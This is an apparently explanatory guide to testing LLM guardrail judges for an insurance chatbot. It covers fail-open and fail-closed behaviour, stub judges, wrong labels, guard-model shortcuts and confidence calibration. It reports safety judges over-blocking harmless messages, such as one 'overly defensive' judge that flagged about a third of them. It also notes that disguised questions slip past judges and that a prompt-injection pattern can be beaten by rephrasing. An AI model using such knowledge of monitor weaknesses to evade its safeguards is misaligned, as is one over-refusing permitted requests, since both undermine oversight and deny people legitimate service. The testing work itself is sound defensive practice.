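The judge may also receive live replies in pieces. When the assistant streams its reply, showing words as the model writes them, Databricks' newer policies by default check overlapping stretches of text and release each stretch that passes. If a later stretch fails, the released text stays visible, so a customer might have read half of a reply that a dry run on the finished text would report as blocked. An operator can prevent this by making the gateway hold the whole reply until the check is complete.

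### Breaking the judge on purpose

Failure handling runs only when the judge fails, so the tester has to cause a failure. She can replace the judge with a stub, a stand-in with one fixed behaviour. Three stubs cover the failures that software can recognise. One returns an error, one never answers, and one returns text that doesn't fit the required format, such as "I'd rather not say".

Databricks lets the operator choose any compatible endpoint as the judge, including one connected to her own server, so she can swap in a stub without changing the rest of the configuration. The silent stub must not respond during either of the gateway's 15-second attempts. If she has set up a backup model for the judge, the gateway will switch to it after a server error, and the error won't reach the failure handling. She has to remove the backup for the test or make it fail too.

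On Databricks, all three stubs should produce a block when the guardrail is enforcing and a silent pass in log mode. The May 2026 documentation gives these blocks different error codes from an ordinary refusal. For example, a timeout returns DEADLINE_EXCEEDED, while a flagged message returns BAD_REQUEST.

If the judge isn't working, a guardrail that fails closed blocks both messages, so the tester can notice the fault only from the blocked windscreen question. A guardrail that fails open lets both through, so the tester can notice it only from the insult. In log mode both messages pass whether or not the judge is working, so the tester has to check that the log contains a verdict.

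The insurer could easily break its judge this way by copying its prompt from NVIDIA's software to Databricks. The prompt ends with "Should the message be blocked (Yes or No)?" Databricks automatically adds an instruction to return a structured record, and warns that a prompt asking for YES or NO conflicts with that instruction and breaks parsing. If the insurer enforced the guardrail, it would block every customer, and somebody would complain within minutes. In log mode nobody would notice the error, because a week with no flags would suggest that there had been no abuse.

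Some products let a message through when the judge fails, even if they are enforcing. LangWatch's *Run an evaluator as a guardrail* describes a call that always returns a "passed" field, so that the operator's program has only one field to check. If the evaluator (LangWatch's term for a judge or other check) fails or skips the message, that field still indicates a pass. A separate "status" field shows whether the evaluator processed the message, so a test should check both fields. LiteLLM's judge also lets the message through after an error or an unreadable verdict, and records the status "guardrail_failed_to_respond".

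Failing open is much easier to defend for a tone check than for a card number check. An operator who has never run the stubs probably doesn't know whether her product fails open or closed.

A dry run needs a separate stub for each kind of judge failure. According to Cisco's *Fail modes*, the company's DefenseClaw software has one setting for malformed replies and another for an unreachable service, and both fail open by default. An operator who set the first to fail closed and tested it with unparseable text might wrongly conclude that an outage would block messages too. Acteon has a single setting for timeouts, web errors, unparseable replies and rate limits, which denies the action by default.

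A gateway can still block messages in log mode. The gateway Apache APISIX can send messages to a detector made by Lakera, and in APISIX's log-only mode, flagged messages pass. But a separate fail-open setting controls what happens after errors and timeouts. It is off by default, so an outage at Lakera blocks traffic that the operator thought she was only observing. In the log-only mode of AISIX, another gateway, a message passes if an outside detector doesn't answer, and the record includes a tag for the cause. If AISIX can't read a request, it refuses the request unless every guardrail that would have read it is set to fail open.

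The stubs are also worth running after an upgrade. AISIX 0.11.0 changed the default from failing open to failing closed, so existing configuration files that didn't specify the setting began blocking messages during outages.

The tester should keep the stubs away from live systems. LiteLLM's gateway, for example, temporarily stops using a model connection that keeps failing. If the judge and the assistant share a connection, a stub that repeatedly returns errors could cut customers off from the assistant.

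A stub that returned a well-formed but wrong label would trigger none of this failure handling, because the software would accept the label.

### Rules that depend on earlier traffic

Some verdicts depend on what happened before the message arrived. Acteon's dry runs save no state, so they can't show a duplicate rule working. The problem also affects systems that save state.

Databricks lets a rule pause a tool call until the user approves it. One of its examples pauses any attempt to delete a code repository. After an approval, the gateway lets identical calls through for an hour, even if their request labels, such as the project label, are different. A tester who sends only one call will see it pause and may conclude that every deletion needs approval. To see how long an approval lasts and what it covers, she has to approve a call, send it again within the hour with a different label, and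 send it once more after the hour is up.

Conversations can create a similar problem without any special rule. Many applications resend the whole conversation with every new message. Suppose a customer types her card number, AISIX blocks the message, and the insurer's application keeps it in the history. When she then asks about her windscreen, the application sends both messages, the rule matches the card number again, and the gateway blocks this request and every later one in that conversation.

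Limiting the check to the latest turn doesn't help in this case, because AISIX counts everything after the assistant's last reply as the latest turn, and the assistant never replied to the card number. The application has to drop the blocked message instead. Databricks says it returns a refusal as a normal assistant turn with a success code to avoid this problem. A tester who sent the insurer's card number and windscreen question in separate conversations would get the right verdict on each, so she would find the fault only if she continued a conversation after a block.

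| Fault | Result of a dry run | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern that matches nothing | Found | The message that must be blocked |
| Prompt that breaks parsing, with the guardrail enforcing | Found | Any harmless message |
| Empty configuration | Found only with the right input | The message that must be blocked |
| Spaced card number passes | Found only with the right input | A violation in an unusual format |
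| Sixteen-digit policy number blocked | Found only with the right input | A permitted message that resembles a violation |
| Rule that fails on a missing field | Found only with the right input | A request without the field |
| Output checks that never run | Found only with the right input | A violating message with the assistant's role |
| Judge that never sees earlier turns | Found only with the right input | A nonsense word in an early turn, and the judge's logged prompt |
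| Wrong behaviour when the judge fails | Found only with the right input | Three stubs, each run in enforcing and log mode |
| Guardrail attached to nothing, or to the wrong model name | Missed by a direct test | A violating message through the live gateway, under the assistant's own model name |
| Route that the gateway doesn't screen | Missed | A violating message or file on that route |
| Streamed text that appears before a block | Missed | A long violating reply, streamed through the gateway |
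| Rules on duplicates, request rates or cached approvals | Missed | A timed sequence of requests in a test system that saves state |
| Blocked message that keeps blocking later ones | Missed | A conversation that continues after a block |

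## Judges that return a valid but wrong label

NVIDIA's sample conversation, with its life insurance question and the reply "You are stupid.", appears in several versions of the company's documentation. The 2026 result, a blocked question and a passed insult, isn't the only one. In NVIDIA's 2025 page for version 25.7.0, both messages pass. The versions also use different models and policies. (The number before the B is the model's size in billions of parameters.)

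| Version | Judge | Policy for users | Policy for replies | Insurance question | Insult |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25.6.0 and 25.7.0 | Llama 3.3 70B | Ten lines | Seven lines, including a ban on abusive language | Pass | Pass |
| 26.3.0 | Llama 3.1 8B | Three lines | Three lines, none on abusive language | Block | Pass |
| 2026 page, one copy | Llama 3.1 8B | Ten lines | The same three lines | Block | Pass |
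| 2026 page, another copy | Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B | Ten lines | The same three lines | Block | Pass |

The 2025 judge's pass contradicts its policy. The example's configuration, shown in NVIDIA's *Create a Guardrail Configuration*, forbids abusive language in replies "even if just a few words". The 2026 judge's pass is arguable because its shorter policy doesn't mention abusive language.

Blocking the insurance question is harder to defend, especially in NVIDIA's version 26.3.0, whose policy for users forbids only harmful data, requests to impersonate someone and explicit content. A life insurer using this judge would block a widow's question about how to claim.

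The table doesn't show that the newer judges are worse. The three 2026 examples cover two models and two policies for users, yet they all print the same result. The 2025 output includes timings that match to the last digit in NVIDIA's pages for 25.6.0 and 25.7.0, so somebody evidently copied the output from one version to the next. Neither the 2025 page nor the 2026 page comments on the result or states that it comes from a real run.

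NVIDIA's *Evaluate NeMo Guardrails Library Performance* reports measured errors from a January 2024 test of a judge that combined OpenAI's GPT-3.5 with a detailed policy. The test used 10,165 user messages from the public ToxicChat dataset, of which 7.2% were harmful. The judge caught 85% of the harmful messages, but only 16% of its flags were correct, so it flagged roughly a third of the harmless messages. NVIDIA calls this "overly defensive". Current models may well do better, but a dry run would have reported each of these false flags as an ordinary block.

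### A judge that always answers "no violation"

The insurer's first three stubs imitated failures that software can recognise. A fourth stub can imitate a wrong label. It ignores the message and always returns the same record (the field names are made up):

```json
{"violation": false, "confidence": 0.99}
```

In the yes-or-no format that NVIDIA's *LLM Self-Check* prescribes, the stub would simply answer "no" every time.

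The insurer puts this stub in place of its real judge and runs its usual checks.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| The judge replies within the time limit | Succeeds |
| The reply is a readable record with both fields | Succeeds |
| The confidence is between 0 and 1 | Succeeds |
| The logged prompt contains the policy and the whole message | Succeeds |
| The rule blocks the card number | Succeeds |
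| The windscreen question passes | Succeeds |
| The judge blocks "Your claims handler is a useless idiot." | Fails |

The last check fails only because the tester wrote down beforehand that the message is an insult. Without that record, the reply would look like a correct label with very high confidence.

Accuracy can hide the fault too. On the insurer's ten labelled messages, a guardrail with this stub gets six right, and one with the real judge gets seven. The difference is small because most of the messages are permitted and the rule still catches the card number. But recall falls from 75% to 25%.

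A tester might also notice, without any labels, that this stub never flags anything. A slightly better stub avoids this by flagging every message that contains the word "idiot". It labels all three of the insurer's standard test messages correctly, so the build pipeline passes. But it would also flag a customer who reports that the other driver called her an idiot, and it would miss insults that don't contain that word. The tests don't catch these errors because a correct label can reveal an error only on the message it belongs to.

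Real judges return wrong labels far more often than unreadable ones, at least on difficult material. Yang, Huang and colleagues tested seven safety judges in *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), using about 35,500 Chinese exchanges in which language models answered deliberately disguised risky questions. Llama Guard 4 returned a readable label every time, but about 6,300 of its labels disagreed with the reference labels. NVIDIA's NemoGuard gave 625 answers that the researchers couldn't convert into a label, and about 6,700 readable labels that disagreed with the reference.

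Other language models produced most of the reference labels, and human experts checked only samples, so some of these disagreements may come from mistakes in the labels. The questions were also much harder than an insurer's normal traffic.

On three types of role-play question, PolyGuard, one of the seven judges, behaved almost like a stub that flags every reply. It flagged between 98.66% and 99.95% of the safe replies, and would have caught nearly every unsafe one for the same reason. In *TRACE*, a PolyGuard model was among the better-balanced ones, so a good result on one benchmark is weak evidence of how a judge will behave on other material.

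### Alarming words in harmless text

A typical guard model reads a text and predicts one word, "safe" or "unsafe". Training rewards the correct word regardless of how the model reaches it. If the phrase "credit card details" appears mostly in unsafe training examples, the model can score well in training by reacting to the phrase and ignoring the rest of the message.

Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, tested whether guard models weigh the whole text or react to suspicious fragments. They showed the models a prompt a little at a time, from left to right, and recorded the estimated probability that it was unsafe. A model that weighs the whole text should change its estimate gradually as evidence builds up, but the estimates often jumped from low to nearly certain when one suspicious fragment appeared. In one example about credit card details, moving the phrase within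 the sentence could reverse the decision.

They also tested guard models on PHTest, a set of harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as "how to kill a mosquito". The table shows those results next to each model's average F1-score on six other datasets, which contain both safe and unsafe text.

| Guard model | Correct on harmless prompts | Average F1-score on mixed text |
|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 2B | 27.92% | 70.13% |
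| WildGuard 7B | 77.03% | 84.83% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 80.21% | 82.75% |
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 87.92% | 84.91% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 94.80% | 78.05% |
| ShieldGemma 27B | 98.03% | 35.65% |

Granite Guardian 2B flagged almost three-quarters of the harmless prompts. WildGuard had nearly the best F1-score on mixed text but flagged about one harmless prompt in four. An operator who chose it for that score could get a lot of complaints.

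The first column is misleading on its own, because the "no violation" stub would score 100%. ShieldGemma 27B comes close to that, but its poor score on mixed text suggests this is partly because it passes too much. The researchers used a cut-off of 0.5 for every model, so an operator might improve the balance by choosing a different one.

LLaDA-Guard is the researchers' own model, and they designed it to avoid shortcuts. It hides some of the words in a text and estimates how well it can fill them in, first on the assumption that the text is unsafe and then on the assumption that it is safe. The score is the difference between two logarithms:

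score = log p(text | unsafe) − log p(text | safe)

Here p(text | unsafe) is the estimated probability of the hidden words if the text is unsafe. A positive score means the hidden words are more probable if the text is unsafe than if it is safe, so the model flags the text. Because the score depends on words throughout the text, one alarming phrase should have less influence. The method needs more computation than predicting one word because, by default, the model fills in three different selections of hidden words assuming the text is safe, and three assuming it is unsafe.

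Lek and colleagues had an interest in the outcome of this comparison, and they chose the rival models' settings, such as running Qwen3Guard in its "strict" mode. LLaDA-Guard beat WildGuard by only 0.08 percentage points on mixed text, and several rivals did better on the harmless prompts. Its advantage is that it does fairly well on both. The tests used English text and general safe-or-unsafe labels, so they don't show how any of these models would apply an insurer's own policy.

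A judge can also wrongly flag harmless prompts more often when they contain more suspicious words. Another test used harmless prompts containing words typical of attacks on an assistant's instructions. A Granite model wrongly flagged 1.8% of prompts with one such word and 10.6% of those with three, while LLaDA-Guard and ShieldGemma flagged none.

Insurance customers often use alarming words because they write about fires, thefts, injuries and deaths. The insurer should test with messages such as "My phone battery exploded and burned the sofa" and "My husband was killed on Tuesday. What do I do about his policy?" The windscreen question is too mild to reveal this problem.

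### The position of the evidence and the user's question

A judge can label the same evidence differently depending on where it appears in the prompt. Lek and colleagues put the decisive words at the beginning, middle or end of a prompt and surrounded them with increasing amounts of harmless filler. Several guard models did much worse when the words came early in a long text. The researchers attribute this partly to the fact that these models process text from left to right and interpret each word using only the words before it. LLaDA-Guard, which uses the text on both sides of a hidden word, scored close to its best wherever the evidence was.

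The insurer can test for this by taking a long, harmless account of a car accident and making three versions, with the same insult at the start, in the middle or at the end. The judge should return "block" for all three. Her standard insult is only seven words long, so testing it alone can't show whether the judge would overlook it in a long complaint.

Output judges that also receive the user's message can mislabel a safe reply because the prompt was unsafe. To measure this, the same researchers paired each of 250 safe replies first with a safe prompt and then with an unsafe one. They asked the judge about the reply, which was identical in both cases, so the label should not have changed.

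With the unsafe prompt, the share of replies flagged rose by 6 percentage points for LLaDA-Guard, 30.8 for WildGuard, 42.4 for Qwen3Guard, and between 13 and 21 for Llama Guard 3, Llama Guard 4 and Granite Guardian. The paper's text loosely summarises this wide range as about 30% for WildGuard and several other models. ShieldGemma and NemoGuard use separate prompt templates for judging messages and replies, and their labels hardly changed.

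Suppose a customer asks the insurer's assistant how to fake a whiplash injury, and the assistant declines and explains how to report a real one. A judge that reacts to the question rather than the reply may block the reply, so the customer gets a canned message instead of a useful answer. To check for this error, the tester can pair the same reply with an honest question about whiplash and compare the labels.

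Judges also label unsafe replies "safe". In an example from Yang and colleagues, a user asks for a translation of a French sentence that praises smoking and dismisses its dangers, and the assistant translates it without comment. The reference label is "unsafe" because the benchmark's rules count a faithful translation of harmful content as harmful. A judge called YuFeng-XGuard labelled the reply "safe", perhaps because translation looks like a harmless task. The operator of a translation service would probably want a different rule, under which "safe" would be correct.

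Hiding the user's message from the output judge prevents it from influencing the label, but some replies make little sense without it. NVIDIA's checks example gives the judge only the reply along with the policy, while a longer example in NVIDIA's guide to self-checks includes both messages. If the insurer switches between these formats, it should retest the output judge even if the policy hasn't changed.

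People can also write text to mislead a judge. All seven judges in *Who Judges the Judges?* missed most of the unsafe replies for two of the 21 kinds of disguise.

### Vague and incomplete policies

Some wrong labels result from how the operator words the judge's prompt. NVIDIA offers a short and a long example prompt for an input judge. With the short one, the judge must decide whether a message would make a model "break moderation policies", but the prompt doesn't define those policies, so the label depends on the judge's own criteria. The long one lists ten conditions and instructs the judge to block any message that meets at least one.

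NVIDIA calls the long prompt more robust but recommends its examples only as a starting point, and says that performance depends strongly on how well the model follows the prompt. A longer list also gives a judge more reasons to block. The overly defensive judge of January 2024 used the long prompt. In a 2023 test reported by NVIDIA, the same GPT-3.5 model with the short prompt allowed 97% of harmless messages and blocked 78% of harmful ones. The two tests used different datasets, so they don't show that the longer prompt caused the extra false positives.

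Small differences in a policy's wording can change which messages break it. One line of the ten-line policy in NVIDIA's checks example says that a user's message "should not share sensitive or personal information", so a judge that blocks a customer for giving her new address is following its instructions. The long prompt in *LLM Self-Check* instead blocks a message if "it asks you to share" such information, so it would allow her message. An insurer needs a customer's new address to update its records, so copying the first wording would block legitimate requests, and a more capable judge might block them even more consistently.

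An incomplete policy can cause misses in the same way. NVIDIA's 2026 policy for replies leaves the judge to decide whether an insult counts as harmful. The longer policy in *LLM Self-Check* requires replies to be polite and to answer the user, and it forbids abusive language, so passing "You are stupid." would plainly be wrong. But it also requires replies to be "non-controversial", which is hard when a reply has to reject somebody's claim.

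The tester should decide whether a surprising label comes from the judge's mistake or a gap in the policy. If two colleagues read only the policy and disagree about how to label the message, she should fix the policy before replacing the judge.

Some judges add a third label for disputed cases, and the operator has to decide whether it means pass or block. Yang and colleagues calculated Qwen3Guard's results both ways from the same labels. Treating disputed cases as unsafe raised the share of unsafe replies caught from 45% to 60% and the share of safe replies wrongly flagged from 7% to 15%.

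Before rewriting a policy, the tester should also check that the judge gave a label at all. A reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers, can reach its token limit before it answers "yes" or "no". According to NVIDIA, the self-check software then treats the empty answer as unsafe and blocks the message by default. The status is "blocked" whether the judge labeled the message unsafe or gave no label, but in the second case the log contains a warning. The remedy is to raise the limit from its default of 1,024 tokens.

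### Exact rules and narrower policies

An operator can limit the damage from wrong labels by leaving less for the judge to decide. If she can state a requirement exactly, as with card numbers or a list of confidential project names, she should write a rule for it. A rule can still be wrong, as the insurer's sixteen-digit pattern was, but its mistakes are easier to find and fix than a judge's.

The operator should also remove the matter from the judge's policy, because either check can block a message on its own. Suppose the insurer corrects its card rule so that customers can quote their policy numbers. If the judge's policy still forbids "sensitive information", the judge may block messages that quote them.

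Rules are much less useful for requirements that people can break in many different words. Red Hat's *Developing LLM guardrail configs locally with NeMo Guardrails* (2026) starts with a single text pattern for detecting prompt injection, text that tries to override the assistant's instructions. Red Hat calls this example "trivial", and an attacker could get around such a pattern by rephrasing the request. Insults can also be rephrased, so the insurer still needs a judge for those.

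An operator can give a judge that returns valid but wrong labels a narrower policy. NVIDIA's software lets the operator split one self-check into several, each with its own prompt and, optionally, its own model. NVIDIA's example uses one judge for inappropriate content in replies and another for leaks of internal data. If a reply gets the wrong label, the tester can see which judge was wrong and rewrite its prompt without affecting the other. The software also won't load a configuration that is missing one of the prompts, so the operator finds that mistake before a dry run.

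NVIDIA presents this as a way to separate concerns and doesn't claim it makes the labels more accurate. Every extra judge adds cost, delay, and another chance to block a legitimate message. If five judges each wrongly flagged 2% of permitted messages, and their mistakes were independent, together they would block almost 10% of those messages. The insurer should split its policy only where the parts require different judgments.

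Narrowing the policy's wording is often enough. For the customer who quoted the other driver, the insurer could change its policy to "Flag a message if the customer insults, threatens or demeans anyone. Do not flag it only because she reports what somebody else said." It should then check that the original quotation passes and that "As my brother would say, your claims handler is an idiot" is flagged. If the second message passes, the new exception lets customers insult staff by pretending to quote someone.

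## Whether confidence scores, repeated runs or a second judge reveal a wrong label

A judge with a narrow, clear policy will still mislabel some messages. The insurer's staff would have much less to read if software could pick out the doubtful labels. Software can collect three kinds of evidence without knowing any correct labels: the judge's confidence score, whether the judge gives the same label when it reads the message again, and whether another judge gives the same label. Each reveals some wrong labels, but all three tend to miss a judge's consistent mistakes.

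### Where a confidence score comes from

Tian, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared three ways of getting a confidence score from a judge:

- Ask the judge to state a number along with its label.
- Run the judge ten times with some randomness and count how many runs return the most common label.
- Read the probabilities that the model assigns to the possible answers when it is about to write one.

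For the last method, the model has a raw score for each answer, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities:

p(yes) = e^(score for yes) / (e^(score for yes) + e^(score for no))

If the raw scores are 3 for "yes" and 1 for "no", the probability of "yes" is about 88%. When the model states its confidence as a number, it generates that number as text instead of calculating it from the raw scores, and it can write 0.95 after almost any label.

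Databricks' judges return a confidence score that doesn't affect the verdict. If a judge omits the score, the gateway defaults to 1.0, so a 1.0 in the log can mean either that the judge returned full confidence or that it returned no score. An operator who looks for doubtful labels by checking the lowest scores first would reach the entries with missing scores last.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, had the same problem when they asked judges for a number between 0 and 1. One judge's answers were unreadable up to 21% of the time. They recorded each unreadable answer as 0.5, which seems a much better default for finding uncertain labels.

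### Expected calibration error

A confidence score is well calibrated if labels with a confidence of 0.8 are right about 80% of the time, and likewise for every other value. The usual measure of the mismatch is expected calibration error, or ECE. To calculate it, an operator sorts the judge's labels into bins by confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with its accuracy:

ECE = sum over bins of (n_b / N) × |accuracy − confidence|

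Here n_b is the number of labels in a bin and N is the total number of labels. An ECE of 0 is perfect. Suppose the insurer's staff check 200 of the judge's labels and get these results:

| Confidence | Labels | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 100 | 80 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| 0.65 | 100 | 60 | 0.60 | 0.05 |

Each bin holds half of the labels, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.10. The judge also made 20 overconfident errors (wrong labels with a confidence above 90%), which is 10% of all its labels.

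If the insurer had a member of staff check every label with a confidence score below 0.9, she would read 100 messages and find 40 of the 60 mistakes. Reading 100 messages at random would find about 30. She would miss the other 20 mistakes because the judge gave them the same score as 80 correct labels.

The software can record a confidence score without knowing the correct label, but calculating the expected calibration error (ECE) requires it. The "Right" column comes from people checking the messages.

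A low ECE doesn't guarantee that the scores are useful either. If the judge had given every label a confidence of 0.70, its ECE would be zero, because 140 of the 200 labels are right, but the scores wouldn't help find the 60 wrong ones. ECE can also be zero when a judge is overconfident on some labels and equally underconfident on others, if both groups fall into one wide bin.

### One judge on different kinds of text

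In the tests of guard models by Lek and colleagues, their own LLaDA-Guard had the lowest average ECE over seven datasets, at 0.0875. Qwen3Guard 8B averaged 0.1384. The averages hide large differences between datasets:

| Guard model | Average of seven datasets | Model replies (XSTest-Response) | User prompts (OpenAI Moderation) | Harmless prompts that look dangerous (PHTest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
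| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 0.088 | 0.019 | 0.160 | 0.151 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.095 | 0.025 | 0.071 | 0.075 |
| WildGuard 7B | 0.109 | 0.021 | 0.206 | 0.238 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.138 | 0.032 | 0.269 | 0.235 |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 0.258 | 0.033 | 0.273 | 0.654 |

All five models are well calibrated on the model replies. An operator who had tested only replies might trust Granite Guardian's confidence, which is nearly worthless on the harmless prompts. The last column probably matters most to an insurer, whose customers write about fires and deaths. Llama Guard 3 does better than LLaDA-Guard in that column.

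Lek and colleagues also measured overconfident errors, again using a cut-off of 90%. LLaDA-Guard had a low rate of these errors as well as a low ECE, while Qwen3Guard's rate was substantially higher.

A different measure, log loss, suggests that some of Llama Guard 4's mistakes are extremely confident. The log loss for a label is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model assigned to the correct answer. A wrong label given with 95% confidence has a log loss of 3.0, and one given with 99.99% confidence has a log loss of 9.2. Llama Guard 4's ECE is slightly better than Qwen3Guard 8B's (0.127 against 0.138), but its average log loss is more than three times as high (1.69 against 0.48).

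In the test with words typical of attacks on an assistant's instructions, WildGuard flagged one of the harmless prompts with 99.44% confidence. Granite's twelve false flags on prompts with three such words had an average confidence of about 71%. An operator who had a person review flags below 90% would probably have caught many of Granite's mistakes but would have missed WildGuard's.

The meaning of a score also depends on how common violations are. LLaDA-Guard turns its score into a probability with the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−score)), which assumes that safe and unsafe texts are equally common. A score of 2.2 gives 90%, or odds of 9 to 1 that the text is unsafe. If only one in a hundred of the insurer's messages breaks the policy, the odds start at 1 to 99, and the same score raises them to about 1 to 11, a probability of 8%. The insurer could correct for this if it knew its own rate of violations.

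A guard model's confidence is much less reliable on tasks it wasn't trained for. *UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) tested public guard models on three unfamiliar benchmarks. One contains records of software agents using tools, and the other two require the model to apply a policy that comes with each example. Every model had an expected calibration error (ECE) above 0.30 on at least one of the three. Qwen3Guard 0.6B, the smallest in its family, had an ECE between 0.02 and 0.10 on eight ordinary tests of prompts and replies, but between 0.39 and 0.50 on the unfamiliar benchmarks. The second range is more relevant to the insurer's judge, which also applies a policy that its maker has never seen.

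These figures also depend on how the model is run. On the OpenAI Moderation dataset, Pham and colleagues report an ECE of 0.045 for Qwen3Guard 0.6B, while Lek and colleagues report 0.288. Lek and colleagues used the model's "strict" mode and also got a lower F1-score, so the two teams probably didn't count the same answers as flags. A published ECE may not hold for an operator's own prompt and settings.

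### Sending the least confident labels to people

Confidence scores are most useful in practice for deciding which labels a person should check. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) tested this with ResponseGuard, a small guard model that reads text and images and returns a probability without writing any reasoning. ResponseGuard mislabelled 17.2% of the test cases. When the half with the lowest confidence were referred elsewhere, its error rate on the rest fell to 5.5%.

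In 1,000 cases, that means 172 mistakes. About 144 are in the half that a person would check, and the other 28 or so would go unchecked. Confidence does help find mistakes here, but using it this way requires a person to check 500 cases.

Na also tested GuardReasoner-VL-3B, a judge that writes out its reasoning before the label, and found that 99.8% of its scores were zero or one. This is presumably because the reasoning has usually settled the label by the time the model writes it. An operator can't send the least confident half of the cases to a person when almost all of them have the same confidence.

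The extreme scores also make it hard to adjust how strict the judge is. When Na capped the false positive rate at 1%, GuardReasoner-VL-3B kept only about a tenth of its recall. Na built ResponseGuard and compared it with only one reasoning judge, so other reasoning judges may behave better. An operator can check her own judge by plotting its scores for a few hundred messages, without needing correct labels.

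A confidence threshold that works in testing may also send far more decisions to people once the messages change. Pham and colleagues trained a small guard model, UniGuard-0.6B, with and without a penalty for badly calibrated scores. For each version, they chose a threshold on development data to maximize the F1-score while leaving at least 80% of decisions to the model. They then applied each threshold unchanged to the three unfamiliar benchmarks.

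| Benchmark | Automatic decisions, no penalty | F1-score on those | Automatic decisions, with penalty | F1-score on those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATBench (agent records) | 34% | 87.5% | 73% | 75.0% |
| PolicyGuardBench (supplied policies) | 42% | 79.9% | 78% | 67.2% |
| DynaBench (supplied policies) | 41% | 85.4% | 76% | 82.3% |

An operator who had planned for people to review 20% of cases would have needed them to review about 60% with the version without the penalty. The penalty brought the workload much closer to the plan.

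Pham and colleagues present this as a clear advantage, but the version without the penalty had higher F1-scores on the cases it kept, probably because it kept only the easy ones. The comparison would be fairer if both versions had kept the same share of cases. As it stands, it shows that the penalty makes the workload more predictable, but not that it makes the automatic decisions more accurate.

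The penalty compares versions of the same case. The researchers rewrote each training case in several forms, such as a prompt, a conversation and an agent's record. If the model is 95% confident about one form but gives the correct label an average probability of only 60% on the others, the training lowers its confidence. An operator who rents a judge can't train it this way, because the method requires access to the model and correct labels for the training cases.

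She can raise her threshold, but this may leave the judge deciding very few cases. Tian and colleagues tested 14 models on JudgeBench, where the judge has to choose the better answer in each of 350 pairs, one correct and one subtly wrong. This differs from a guardrail's task, but it has the advantage that the correct choice is usually a matter of fact. The counts below for GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, are calculated from the study's percentages.

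| GPT-4.1's stated confidence | Pairs | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Within 5 points of 0% or 100% | 4 | 4 |
| Within 10 points | 133 | 111 |
| Within 15 points | 260 | 180 |
| Any | 350 | 221 |

The model's choices were more accurate when its stated confidence was extreme, but one in six of its choices in the 10-point band was wrong. The only band without mistakes contained four pairs.

### Correcting the scores

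An operator can correct overconfident scores after the judge has produced them. The simplest method, temperature scaling, converts each confidence to log-odds, divides by a number T, and converts back. If T is greater than 1, all scores move toward 0.5. (This T has nothing to do with the "temperature" setting that controls how much a model's answers vary.)

In the insurer's example, T = 2 would lower the scores of 0.95 to about 0.81 and those of 0.65 to about 0.58. These are closer to the two groups' accuracies of 0.80 and 0.60, so the ECE would fall from 0.10 to about 0.02. The judge would no longer make any overconfident errors, because none of its scores would be above 0.9.

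Temperature scaling doesn't correct any of the 60 wrong labels. It preserves the order of the scores, so the 100 least confident labels are the same as before and contain the same 40 mistakes. The insurer gets a more accurate estimate of how often each group is wrong, which helps it decide how many labels to check, but it has no better way to tell which labels in a group are wrong.

The insurer also needs to choose T and may want to reuse a value from another task. Afrin and Shihab tested whether such corrections transfer. They used eight judges and eight tasks, including arithmetic, summaries and computer code, and moved each correction from one task to another, for a total of 448 transfers. They compared temperature scaling with Platt scaling, which multiplies the log-odds by one number and adds another. The table shows how often each correction left the scores less accurate than no correction.

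| Method | Where the correction came from | Made the scores worse |
|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | One other task | 34% |
| Temperature scaling | The seven other tasks together | 17% |
| Temperature scaling | One other task | 13% |
| Platt scaling | 16 labelled examples from the new task | 12% |
| Temperature scaling | 16 labelled examples from the new task | 9% |

The paper emphasises the contrast between 34% and 9%, but those results differ in both the method and the source of the labels. Temperature scaling does fairly well, at 13%, when fitted with labels from another task, and with so few judges and tasks, the gap between 13% and 9% could be chance. Labels from the new task make a much clearer difference to Platt scaling.

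The risk was higher with four larger judges, whose original scores were better. Platt scaling fitted on another task made their scores worse in 55% of transfers. All the judges rated whether answers were correct, and each task had only 40 examples, so the exact rates may not apply to a judge that looks for insults.

Afrin and Shihab prove that, even with unlimited data from other tasks, no method can guarantee calibration on a new task without labels from that task or an assumption about how it relates to the old one. Their proof uses two imaginary sets of messages with the same text and the same score. The judge is right 25% of the time in one set and 75% in the other. A method without labels has to assign the same corrected confidence to both. If that confidence is 0.5, it is off by 0.25 in each set, and any other number is further off in one of them.

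Knowing the judge's overall accuracy on the new task isn't enough to tell whether its confidence scores identify wrong labels. Suppose half of its labels have a confidence of 0.25 and half have 0.75, and those groups are right 25% and 75% of the time. The judge is perfectly calibrated and 50% accurate overall. If the groups swapped accuracies, it would still be 50% accurate, but an operator who sent only the low-confidence labels to her reviewers would be sending mostly correct labels and trusting mostly wrong ones.

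### Running the judge again

Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, so a judge may label the same message differently on different runs. If it does, the insurer can conclude that at least one of the labels is wrong, even without knowing which.

A judge can label the same message differently from one run to the next, which is a good reason to send each test message several times. If a judge labels a message correctly in 80% of runs, a single run in the build pipeline has a 20% chance of showing a failure, while five runs have a 67% chance of showing at least one. The tester should use the same settings as the live system, because a judge with its randomness turned off will usually repeat its answer, making the extra runs pointless.

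More often, a judge repeats its mistakes. Na had GuardReasoner-VL-3B write its reasoning five times for each case and compared the labels in pairs. Two runs disagreed on only 2.5% of text cases and 7.8% of image cases.

That 2.5% disagreement rate limits how many text errors repeated runs could fix. If the judge mislabels a message with probability q, where q is less than one half, a majority vote over many runs would usually correct the mistake. Two runs on that message disagree with probability 2q(1 − q), which is at least q because 1 − q is more than one half. Random errors of this kind can therefore affect at most 2.5% of the text labels.

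The judge's total error rate is probably much higher. ResponseGuard, whose F1-score on text replies is similar to the judge's, mislabelled 15.3% of text cases in the same study. If GuardReasoner-VL-3B is about as accurate, at least five in six of its mistakes would remain however many times the run was repeated.

An operator also can't find wrong labels by looking for cases where the judge wrote longer reasoning. Na found a correlation of −0.03 between the length of the judge's reasoning and whether its label was right.

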